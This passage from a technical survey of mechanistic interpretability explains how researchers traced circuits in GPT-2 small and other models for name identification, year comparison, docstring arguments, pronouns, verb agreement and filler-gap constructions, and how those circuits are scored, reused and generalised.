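| Mary, John … John | same | same | 3.55 | 3.30 | Mary |
| Alice, Tom … Tom | same | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 | no single name |
| John, Mary … Mary | same | reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 | John |
| John, Mary … John | reversed | same | −0.99 | −1.32 | Mary |
| Tom, Alice … Tom | reversed | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 | no single name |
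| Mary, John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 | John |

The name-based rule fails in the third and fourth rows. In the fourth, John is the repeated name in both prompts, so the rule predicts no change, but the model switches its preference to John. If the researchers had tried only the last kind of swap, in which position and identity change together, the name-based rule would have looked correct. The rule "avoid the position where the repeated name first appeared" gets the preferred name right in all six rows. It is as short as the original rule and gives the same answers on the templates.

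The fifth column comes from a regression. P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the original identity, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reversed one. The weights of 2.31 and 0.99 come from Wang and colleagues, and Mueller and colleagues' later benchmark quotes them. The reported mean error is 7% of the ordinary logit difference. All six fitted values are too low, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would remove much of that error.

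The position signal starts with the earlier heads. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations that carried an altered position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal presumably has another source, perhaps the second "John", to which the S-inhibition heads attend.

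Researchers took longer to establish what "position" means here. Lengthening the start of the source sentence, without changing the distance between the two Johns, left the logit difference almost the same (3.57 instead of 3.56). The signal is therefore not a simple count from the beginning of the text, and Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly about the distance between the two occurrences. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the signal as an instruction to avoid the first name or the second name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a method that splits activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They found, more specifically, that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes after the word "and". When they kept that relation fixed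 and changed everything else in the prompt, 93% of the logit difference remained.

Testing on the 15 original templates could not have shown which of these descriptions is right, because they make the same predictions there. If John is the second name, he also follows "and" and stands closer to his second mention. The predictions differ for sentences that introduce the two people in some other way.

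### Testing the two signals separately

Wang and colleagues always replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads together, so they showed that the heads carry two signals but not that the signals are separate inside them. Mueller and colleagues tested this. They wrote a causal model with one variable for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. Its output is a predicted logit difference, so it makes a more detailed prediction than a rule that only outputs a name. They repeated the swaps on their own larger set of templates, left out the unrelated names, and fitted new weights:

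logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005P + 0.768T

This gives 2.82 for an unaltered prompt, 1.29 if only the identity changes, −1.19 if only the position changes, and −2.73 if both do.

They then looked for a part of the four heads that stands for each variable, swapped that part alone, and compared the model's logit difference with the prediction. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

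| Where the variable is sought | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads, best division found | 2.45 (heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6) | 2.82 (head 8.10) |
| Directions within the heads, found by DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Position is clearly spread over several heads. Assigning it to head 7.3 alone gives an error of 12.03, and no single head does better than 5.81. The evidence that identity is located in head 8.10 is weaker, because head 7.9 alone does equally well (2.80), even though head 7.9 also belongs to the best set for position. DAS does better than whole heads for both variables, which suggests that single heads carry a mix of the two signals.

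An error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.5 logits. That is small compared with the change of 4.0 that the causal model predicts when the position flips, but about the same size as the change of 1.5 it predicts for identity. Much of the error comes from variation between prompts rather than from where the variables are. The causal model predicts 2.82 for every unaltered prompt, but in Wang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the logit difference is around 40% of its mean, or 1.4 logits, which would by itself produce a squared error of about 2. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the two variables predict the average effect of a swap quite well and explain almost nothing about why the language model is more confident on one sentence than on another.

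Some of the variation may come from the order of the names. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For every place where a head attends, their method identifies which earlier components, and which directions in their outputs, the head needed in order to attend there. When they grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each order of the names. The choice of template made no clear difference.

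The two groups share many of their signals, but name mover 9.9 receives very different ones in each. When the right name is the second of the pair, four heads mark it with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and 9.9 attends to the name because the two match. So in these prompts the heads seem to point towards the right name as much as away from the wrong one. When the right name comes first, 9.9 depends on vaguer signals about parallel structure.

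Franco and colleagues warn that labels of this kind are suggestive, not conclusive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their test for having a meaningful label. But the grouping does not depend on the labels, and it implies that the 26-head circuit averages over two somewhat different procedures. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the template instead.

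### Heads that lower the right answer

Two heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, make the model worse at the task. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues report that ablating either head raises the circuit's logit difference to between 3.1 and 3.3, and ablating both raises it to 4.07. No step of the rule corresponds to what these heads do. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

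In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a better description by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again because it has just occurred. When the model is about to repeat a word like this, head 10.7 attends back to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except suppress words the model was already predicting. The stripped-down head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

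In the name task, the right answer is a word that has already appeared, so a head that usually prevents mistakes works against the right answer. Someone who studied only this task would have described the head as opposing the right answer, and would have made poor predictions about its behaviour elsewhere. The hedging idea may still be partly right. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident on ordinary text, but McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why training produces such heads.

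### What happens when the name movers are gone

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. If the name movers carry out the last step of the rule, ablating them should have left the model unable to give the answer.

They repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated and found that other heads had taken over the name movers' role. They kept the eight with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. The cut-off was an effect of at least 2%, which they call arbitrary. These eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four act like weak name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

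The negative heads also contribute to the recovery. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it and more when they are not. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" made little difference to most of the backup heads, so something else in that output must control them. The researchers had expected the removed part to be the trigger.

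Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw similar compensation during factual recall in language models trained without it. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly compensated.

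Some of the recovery comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so layer normalisation scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that, on the tokens examined, the rescaling changed in this direction 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

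The three-step rule predicts the intact model's answers well, but it predicts the damaged model's answers badly because it has one output step and no backup. This matters for using circuits to edit models, because removing the part that normally produces a behaviour may not remove the behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues learned from the backup heads that a circuit can reproduce a model's score yet leave out parts that the model can use. They therefore set three tests. Let M be the model, C the circuit and m the average logit difference. C \ K is the circuit with the heads in set K also ablated, and M \ K is the full model with only those heads ablated.

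Faithfulness requires the circuit to score about as well as the model:

|m(M) − m(C)| should be small

For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. This measure is simpler than the ratio defined earlier, which uses the empty model. The result also depends on details of the evaluation. An appendix to the paper lists the circuit's score as 2.62, which would be 74%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Since m is an average over prompts, a circuit can score higher than the model on some sentences and lower on others and still have a small gap.

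The naive circuit shows that this test is easy to pass. It has 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads, and two duplicate-token heads. Its gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would prefer it. It leaves out the negative heads, which lower the score, and the backup heads, which can raise it, and the effects of these two omissions may roughly cancel.

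Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both suffer the same damage:

|m(C \ K) − m(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C

For example, suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that whole mechanism, ablating K leaves the circuit unable to do the task while the model still can, so the gap becomes large. The naive circuit fails in a similar way because it lacks the backups that replace the name movers in the full model when they are ablated.

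Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. The full circuit stayed close to the model for random sets and for whole classes of heads. The third method built sets greedily, at each step adding the head with the largest effect from a random selection. The greedy search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what such mixed sets have in common, so we can't tell from the failure what the circuit is missing. The naive circuit did about as badly on the greedy search. Including the backup and negative heads therefore makes the circuit better at predicting the effects of the kinds of damage its designers had in mind, but not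 of the worst cases.

Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to make a difference in some situation:

|m(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − m(C \ K)| should be large for at least one set K

Because some heads can do the same job as others, the researcher can ablate a head's possible substitutes before testing it. With all four S-inhibition heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 raises it to 1.01, while restoring head 7.3 raises it only to 0.43. Every head in the circuit passed the test, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

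This test is easy to pass, since the researcher can choose a favourable K for each head. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass with a change in score from 0.41 to 0.45. The formula also ignores the direction of the effect. Name mover 9.6 passes because ablating it after the other two name movers raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11, although its name suggests the score should fall. The test shows that each of the 26 heads affects the score, but not that each has the role the account gives it.

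### MLP layers and other gaps

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, but the experiments that test it leave all 12 MLP layers running, so a fuller description would include every MLP layer. Ablating the first MLP layer makes the model favour the wrong name. Ablating any one of the others has little effect, but ablating all eleven together brings the logit difference down to −1.1. The later MLP layers are therefore necessary as a group, but the account includes no role for them. Similarly, Franco and colleagues' method can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused the layer to produce it.

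Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", although the rest of the mechanism depends on it. They did not check in the model's weights how the duplicate-token heads recognise a repeated name, citing lack of time. They were also unsure how the induction heads, which normally help to predict the next word, come to supply a position here. Nanda lists several of these points as open problems in the notes to *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with three of the researchers. The notes also list the role of the MLP layers and the conditions under which backup heads take over.

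The circuit only partly carries over to other models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, and found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reconstructs the circuit in GPT-2 medium more fully and finds the same main sequence, in which some heads detect the repeated name, others send an inhibitory signal, and mover heads copy the remaining name. GPT-2 medium has one active negative head, while GPT-2 small has two. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the original study, remarks in the notes to Nanda's discussion that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size as GPT-2 small, performs the task through a chain of MLP layers. If so, searching only the attention heads would miss most of GPT-Neo's method.

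## Other narrow language behaviours traced to components

The account of the name task almost entirely omits the MLP layers. In 2023 other researchers applied path patching and similar methods to new tasks, and in some of these the MLP layers perform most of the computation. Later studies have examined grammar, larger models and how circuits change during training.

### Comparing years

After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next two digits should be greater than 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small manages this. They filled the template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, and left out start years that the model reads as a single token. Many answers are right, so they replaced the logit difference between two tokens with a sum over all the two-digit numbers:

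probability difference = (total probability of end years above the start year) − (total probability of the others)

GPT-2 small averages 81.7%. Its probabilities rise sharply just after the start year and drop 15 to 20 years later, presumably because few wars last longer than that.

In the contrast prompts, the start year ends in 01, so a component that relies on the start year will favour almost every number. Path patching with these prompts led to the following account:

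1. Find the last two digits of the start year.
2. Copy them to the end of the prompt.
3. Raise the probability of every two-digit number above them.

Seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) carry out the first two steps. They attend from the end of the prompt to "32", and their output on its own would favour "32" as the next token. MLP layers 8 to 11 carry out the third step. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above 32, layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the first fifty of those years, and layer 8 affects the output mostly through the other three layers.

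When the researchers fed the contrast prompts to everything outside this circuit, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they fed the contrast prompts to the circuit instead, the difference fell to −36.6%. The circuit separates the years just before and just after the start year more sharply than the whole model does, so something outside the circuit normally makes this separation less sharp.

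The third step describes what the MLP layers achieve but not how they do it. Each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 adds a fixed pattern to the logits, scaled by how active the neuron is. A fixed pattern can't have its boundary at 32 for one prompt and at 57 for another, so no single neuron can compare years. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough comparison, and adding more sharpens it. Hanna and colleagues also found that the activations entering these layers are arranged in order of year, which could support a comparison, but removing the relevant dimensions changed little. They could not rule out that the MLP layers work as a lookup table, with a stored set of later years for each start year.

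The circuit also works on some prompts outside its template. With everything else ablated, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about something that "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it should not. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicts numbers above 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it uses other components and repeats 32. Someone who assumed that the model understands the order of years would have predicted both outputs incorrectly.

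*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes a later automatic search that found a different set of heads with a similar score. With all the MLP layers left in place, the new heads scored 0.761 and the original ones 0.768.

### Argument names in Python docstrings

Also in 2023, Heimersheim and Janiak studied a much smaller model, trained on English text and Python code, with four layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. A docstring is a description at the top of a Python function, and one common style lists the function's arguments in order, each after the word "param". If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and its docstring has already covered load and size, the word after the next "param" should be "files". The model predicts such argument names correctly about 75% of the time.

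Several procedures would give this answer. The model could count the lines and take the third argument, or it could take the first argument not yet covered. It could also find the last argument covered and take the one that follows it in the definition. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model both counts and matches to some degree, although either would be enough. To isolate matching, they added extra arguments to the definition so that the other procedures gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% by chance. They described the matching procedure as follows:

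1. In the definition, record next to each argument which argument came before it (heads 1.4 and 2.0).
2. At the last "param", look back to the word that followed the previous "param", which is "size" (heads 0.2 and 1.4).
3. Attend to the argument in the definition that came after "size", and copy it (heads 3.0 and 3.6).

When the researchers resampled all heads except these five and three helpers, the model predicted the right argument 42% of the time. Keeping three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's accuracy. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some parts of the model reduce accuracy on this task too.

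The steps read like a program, but in the last one, heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to all the arguments, and only about twice as much to the right one. The average logit difference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one is 0.5, which corresponds to odds of about 5 to 3. Head 1.4 attends to the preceding tokens in the definition but acts as an induction head in the docstring. A follow-up study of the same head on ordinary training text found many more behaviours, so a label such as "induction head" may be true of a head only on certain tokens. The model gets 3,536 of Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 docstring prompts wrong, which makes the task a much better test of error agreement than the name task.

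### Pronouns, from a name to a mixture

GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Mathwin and colleagues looked for the circuit during a weekend research event in 2023. They used ACDC, the automatic search method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC works backward from the output and deletes every connection that it can patch from a contrast prompt without much effect. The contrast prompts here began with "That person" instead of a name. The search suggested three steps:

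1. Process the name where it occurs (head 0.4 and the first MLP layer, followed by MLP layers 3 and 5).
2. Move the result to the word "is" (heads 4.3 and 6.0, followed by MLP layer 7).
3. Move it from "is" to the end of the prompt and raise the matching pronoun (heads 9.7 and 10.9, with MLP layers 10 and 11).

The stop at "is" was surprising early evidence that models gather information about a phrase at a later, less meaningful word. The circuit kept 65% of the model's performance with 5% of its pairs of heads and token positions. Commenting on the project, Neel Nanda called the 5% figure somewhat inflated, because most words in the sentence have no bearing on the pronoun. He also suggested using a name of the other gender as the contrast. The original contrast, "that person", removes the name as well as its gender, so the circuit may include parts that only detect that there is a name.

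The steps describe how information moves through the model but leave out the fact that decides the answer: Dave is usually a man's name. No short rule gives the gender of a name, so the model must have stored the association, probably in its MLP layers. The circuit would not help someone predict which pronoun the model would use for "Robin".

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on prompts in which the context determines the correct pronoun. The passages introduce a technician as "they" and mention a customer as "she", and the model must then supply the technician's pronoun. The right answer is "they". A model that repeats the latest pronoun answers "she", and one that follows the gender stereotype answers "he".

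In the six models where the researchers trained DAS, they found a subspace for each of the three tendencies, with a best interchange intervention accuracy between 0.60 and 1.00. The subspace for the latest pronoun was distinct, but the other two overlapped. No single tendency explained the models' behaviour, while a weighted mixture of all three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of it. The mixture combines probabilities that the researchers obtained by patching the same model, so it describes how the tendencies combine but can't be used to predict a pronoun from the text alone.

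### Verb agreement in English and other languages

In the head-noun rule for verb agreement, a variable called Number holds the number of the subject. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found something much like it in Gemma 2B, a model from Google. Their English prompts put a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager", and the model had to choose between "has" and "have". In outline, the procedure is:

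1. Take the number of the subject noun.
2. Carry it to the end of the prompt as a value along one direction in the residual stream (head 13.7).
3. Raise the plural verbs if the value is positive and the singular verbs if it is negative (a few neurons in the later MLP layers).

One neuron in layer 13 contributes most to the third step. Neurons in Gemma's MLP layers can take negative values, so this one can make "are" and "were" more likely after a plural subject and "is" and "was" more likely after a singular one.

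For Spanish sentences, the model uses the same head and neuron, along with some neurons in layer 17 that respond to languages other than English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This changed singular verbs to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. The researchers had not fitted the direction to Spanish, so this transfer is strong evidence for it. Two related models, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, each have a corresponding head, although in Gemma 2 2B the intervention fully reversed the verb's number only for plural subjects.

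This account is incomplete at the start of the second step. Head 13.7 attends broadly across the sentence, with no strong focus on the subject. The head-noun rule differs from the nearest-noun rule only in which noun it uses, and the circuit does not show how the model selects that noun.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. They gave the models a verb and a pronoun, asked for the verb form, and mapped how much each attention head mattered. The maps were similar across the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, and most similar when the researchers measured only the preference for one ending over another. Languages without such endings had less similar maps. English fell in between, and came closest to the inflecting languages in the third person singular, where its verbs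 change. Gidi and colleagues dropped every prompt that a model got wrong, so their results concern only successful agreement.

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) studies how GPT-2 small chooses "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". A small fraction of the model is enough for the basic version of this task, but more complex versions require considerably more of it.

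### An agreement circuit during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (October 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved along the way. They studied the billion-parameter Pythia-1b and ten training runs of a smaller model. Their prompts were phrases such as "The key to the cabinet", each paired with a version that had a plural subject. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose the right verb for both phrases.

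Pythia-1b reached 99.0% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and finished at 94.8%. Its behaviour was roughly stable after the first 2% of training, but its mechanism kept changing. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and the neurons that had worked with the layer 15 heads gradually came to work with it. (The main head in Gemma 2B has the same label by coincidence.) None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

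The circuits also tended to shrink during training, though not steadily. The researchers counted the neurons at the subject needed for half of the effect on agreement. In Pythia-1b the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the count rose substantially again after training briefly became unstable.

For the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plural subjects. Head 13.7 carries their signal to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons adjust the verb. The first ten are about as inactive on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns, so the circuit seems to treat the singular as the default. That would fit the models' behaviour very early in training, when they always rated singular verbs as more likely.

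The researchers scored the circuit with two ratios. Let G be the average log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one.

necessity = (G − G with the circuit's activations averaged) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with activations from the partner sentence) / (G − score of the partner sentence)

The partner's score is negative because it is measured for the same two verbs. G was 3.48. Averaging the circuit's activations reduced it to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Inserting the partner's activations brought it to −2.29. A complete reversal would have brought it to −3.48, so sufficiency was 83%. Intervening on the head and all roughly 115,000 neurons in the same layers and positions gave 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit still scored 73% and 82%, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

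Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and acknowledge that this involved judgement calls. They left out the first MLP layer because ablating it breaks the whole model, and they suspect that this layer creates the number signal that the circuit carries. At the end of training, Pythia-1b's errors came from sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject. The nearest-noun rule predicts these errors, but a circuit that only carries the subject's number does not explain when they will happen.

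Tracing the same behaviour twice may produce different lists of components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 agreement circuits from five models, extracted using sentences with common or rare nouns. On average, the circuits kept between 89.5% and 93.8% of each model's accuracy. Circuits for common and rare nouns had different connections, but circuits from repeated samples of the same kind of noun differed about as much.

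### Questions, relative clauses and other gaps

"I know who the man liked" is a complete sentence, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Linguists call "who" a filler and the missing object a gap. The same dependency occurs in relative clauses, in clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked", and in several other constructions. Most theories of grammar treat these as variations on one pattern, which suggests a simple procedure:

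1. Notice a filler.
2. Keep a record that a gap is due.
3. After the verb, predict the end of the clause instead of an object.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for the record in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used DAS to learn a single direction from some constructions, then tested swaps along it on others. If swaps along a direction learned from questions also make the model predict a gap in a cleft, the two constructions share at least part of their mechanism.

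The directions transferred to constructions left out of training. At every position in one-clause sentences, their effect on these constructions was larger than on two control tasks, one of which was verb agreement. But how well they transferred varied in ways that the three steps do not predict. Swaps worked better when both fillers were animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), although animacy makes no difference to the grammar. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work well on rare ones, except that those from relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, transferred poorly. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also lost most of their effect at the first verb of two-clause sentences, and regained it only gradually.

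Boguraev and colleagues leave open whether the models follow the grammatical rule noisily or the rule is also less sharp in people than linguists assume. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) takes the result as evidence that the constructions share a representation but contribute to it unequally. Either way, the evidence is about a direction in the output of whole layers. It does not identify which heads and MLP layers detect the filler or use the record, so there is no circuit to score.

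### Rules and graded pushes

| Behaviour | What decides the answer | Main result | Least understood part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Many small pushes on a hundred numbers | 89% of the probability difference | How the MLP layers compare |
| Docstring argument | A match between two places in the text | 42% right (full model 56%) | Why the model also counts |
| Pronoun for a name | A stored association | 65% of performance | How the MLP layers store gender |
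| Verb agreement (Pythia-1b) | The strength of one signal | 78% necessary, 83% sufficient | Where the signal comes from |
| Filler and gap | The strength of one signal | Transfer between constructions | Which components are involved |

The percentages use different measures, so they cannot be used to rank the explanations. The docstring procedure is the closest to a discrete rule, because it picks out one word and copies it, much as the model does in the name task. Agreement depends on a variable with only two values, singular and plural, but the model represents it as a quantity. A rule using only those two values can predict which verb form gets the higher probability, but not by how much, or when a nearby noun will override it. The year task is the furthest from a discrete rule. The rule "greater than" correctly divides the numbers into two groups but does not predict how the probabilities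 vary within each group, such as the drop after 15 to 20 years.

The accounts generally explain how information moves better than how it is then processed. Researchers can read a head's attention weights directly, while an MLP layer's effect may be the sum of hundreds of small contributions. This is probably one reason the docstring account, which concerns a model without MLP layers, is the most complete of the three from 2023. The small agreement circuit in Pythia-1b shows that MLP layers can sometimes be described neuron by neuron, but its task requires only one yes-or-no distinction.

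### The same heads in different tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* gives the best-known evidence that different tasks share circuit components. Without such sharing, explaining a model one task at a time would be impractical. The study compared the name task in GPT-2 medium with a task that describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The main difference is that the colour circuit has heads that steer the copying towards the right object, where the name circuit has inhibition heads.

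GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads from the name task were active but spread their signal over all the colours. As a proof of concept, the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit work as it does in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as the account of the name task predicted. This is one of the few cases in which an algorithm found on one task correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on another.

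Heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to both the name circuit and the year circuit in GPT-2 small, so the same study's report of essentially no overlap between the two is a little too strong. In the name task these are induction heads. The year prompt ends with the second "17", and "32" follows the first, so the two heads probably do the same job there. Head 9.7, which helps to produce the pronoun, is also a backup name mover. A head's usual behaviour may therefore predict what it does on a new prompt better than its role in one circuit does.

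Tasks that seem closely related do not always share more components. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for five tasks that test grammar and similar formal knowledge with circuits for five that test the use of language. The circuits for the formal tasks did not overlap especially strongly, although they performed each other's tasks better than the overlap would suggest. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of heads between a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language, but both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may only help to produce the answer. The paper recommends assuming neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

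## Changed prompts and the model's own mistakes

Most of the scores so far come from prompts built like those used to find the circuit, and several studies dropped every prompt that the model got wrong. Rewording the prompts, or looking only at the model's errors, gives a harder test. The name task is the best-studied case, and both the three-step rule and the 26-head circuit do much worse on these harder tests than on the usual prompts.

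### Repeating both names

The three-step rule returns nothing when an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", makes both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues compared such prompts with a control in which the extra sentence was about John and so did not change the rule's answer.

| Added sentence | Average logit difference | Probability of the right name | Prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name |
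|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the mere presence of an extra sentence as the cause. Wang and colleagues tried doubling both names because the circuit relies on detecting repeats, so their account predicted that the model would get worse. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the account. It also doesn't predict how much worse the model would get, or explain why the model still prefers Mary on three quarters of the prompts. A version of the account that uses the repeated name's position instead of the name itself fitted the swapping experiments better, but it doesn't help here because there are now two positions to avoid. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from John, attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They may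 suppress both names, and John more strongly, but Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

Larger models answer such prompts almost perfectly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao, includes a version in which Mary "was talking on the phone". GPT-2 small was right on 68.4% of these prompts, Qwen2.5-7B on 99.8% and Llama-3.1-8B on all of them. The two larger models therefore can't be using the three-step rule alone.

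### A circuit that does better than the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the original circuit on prompts of this kind. Their doubled prompts add "Mary was happy", and their tripled prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each type and measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect score is 1. They then searched for a new circuit for each prompt type.

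| Prompts | Model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | New circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | | |
| Doubled | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| Tripled | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The model's confidence in "Mary" falls steadily, while the original circuit's confidence barely changes. If the circuit carried out the three-step rule, it should have failed on the doubled prompts. It should also have failed on the tripled prompts, or output "John" if it suppresses the most frequent name.

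Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits. The 26 heads belong to the circuit only at particular positions in the sentence, and this matters as follows:

1. In the full model, a head runs at every position. On a doubled prompt, the heads that detect repeats therefore respond at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The original circuit includes these heads only at the second "John", because in ordinary prompts no other name repeats.
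3. To test the circuit, the researcher replaces everything outside it with averages over prompts with three different names. This erases the signal that Mary is repeated.
4. The S-inhibition heads now receive a repeat signal only for John, so they steer the name movers away from him.
5. The name movers copy "Mary".

The ablation has removed the evidence against the right answer. The researchers also labelled the positions by role, and "John" is the wrong answer because he is the giver. The test therefore already contains part of the solution. This makes no difference on ordinary prompts, so nobody had noticed it there.

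The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". One of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads show the same shift. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small usually still gets the answer right.

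The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. For the doubled prompts, Nainani and colleagues added 10 connections to the original 110, all carrying information from the second "Mary". For the tripled prompts, they added another 10 from the third "Mary". The searches found no new heads because the original ones already do the same job wherever a name repeats. The added connections lower the score, as they should, because they let the model suppress the correct name too.

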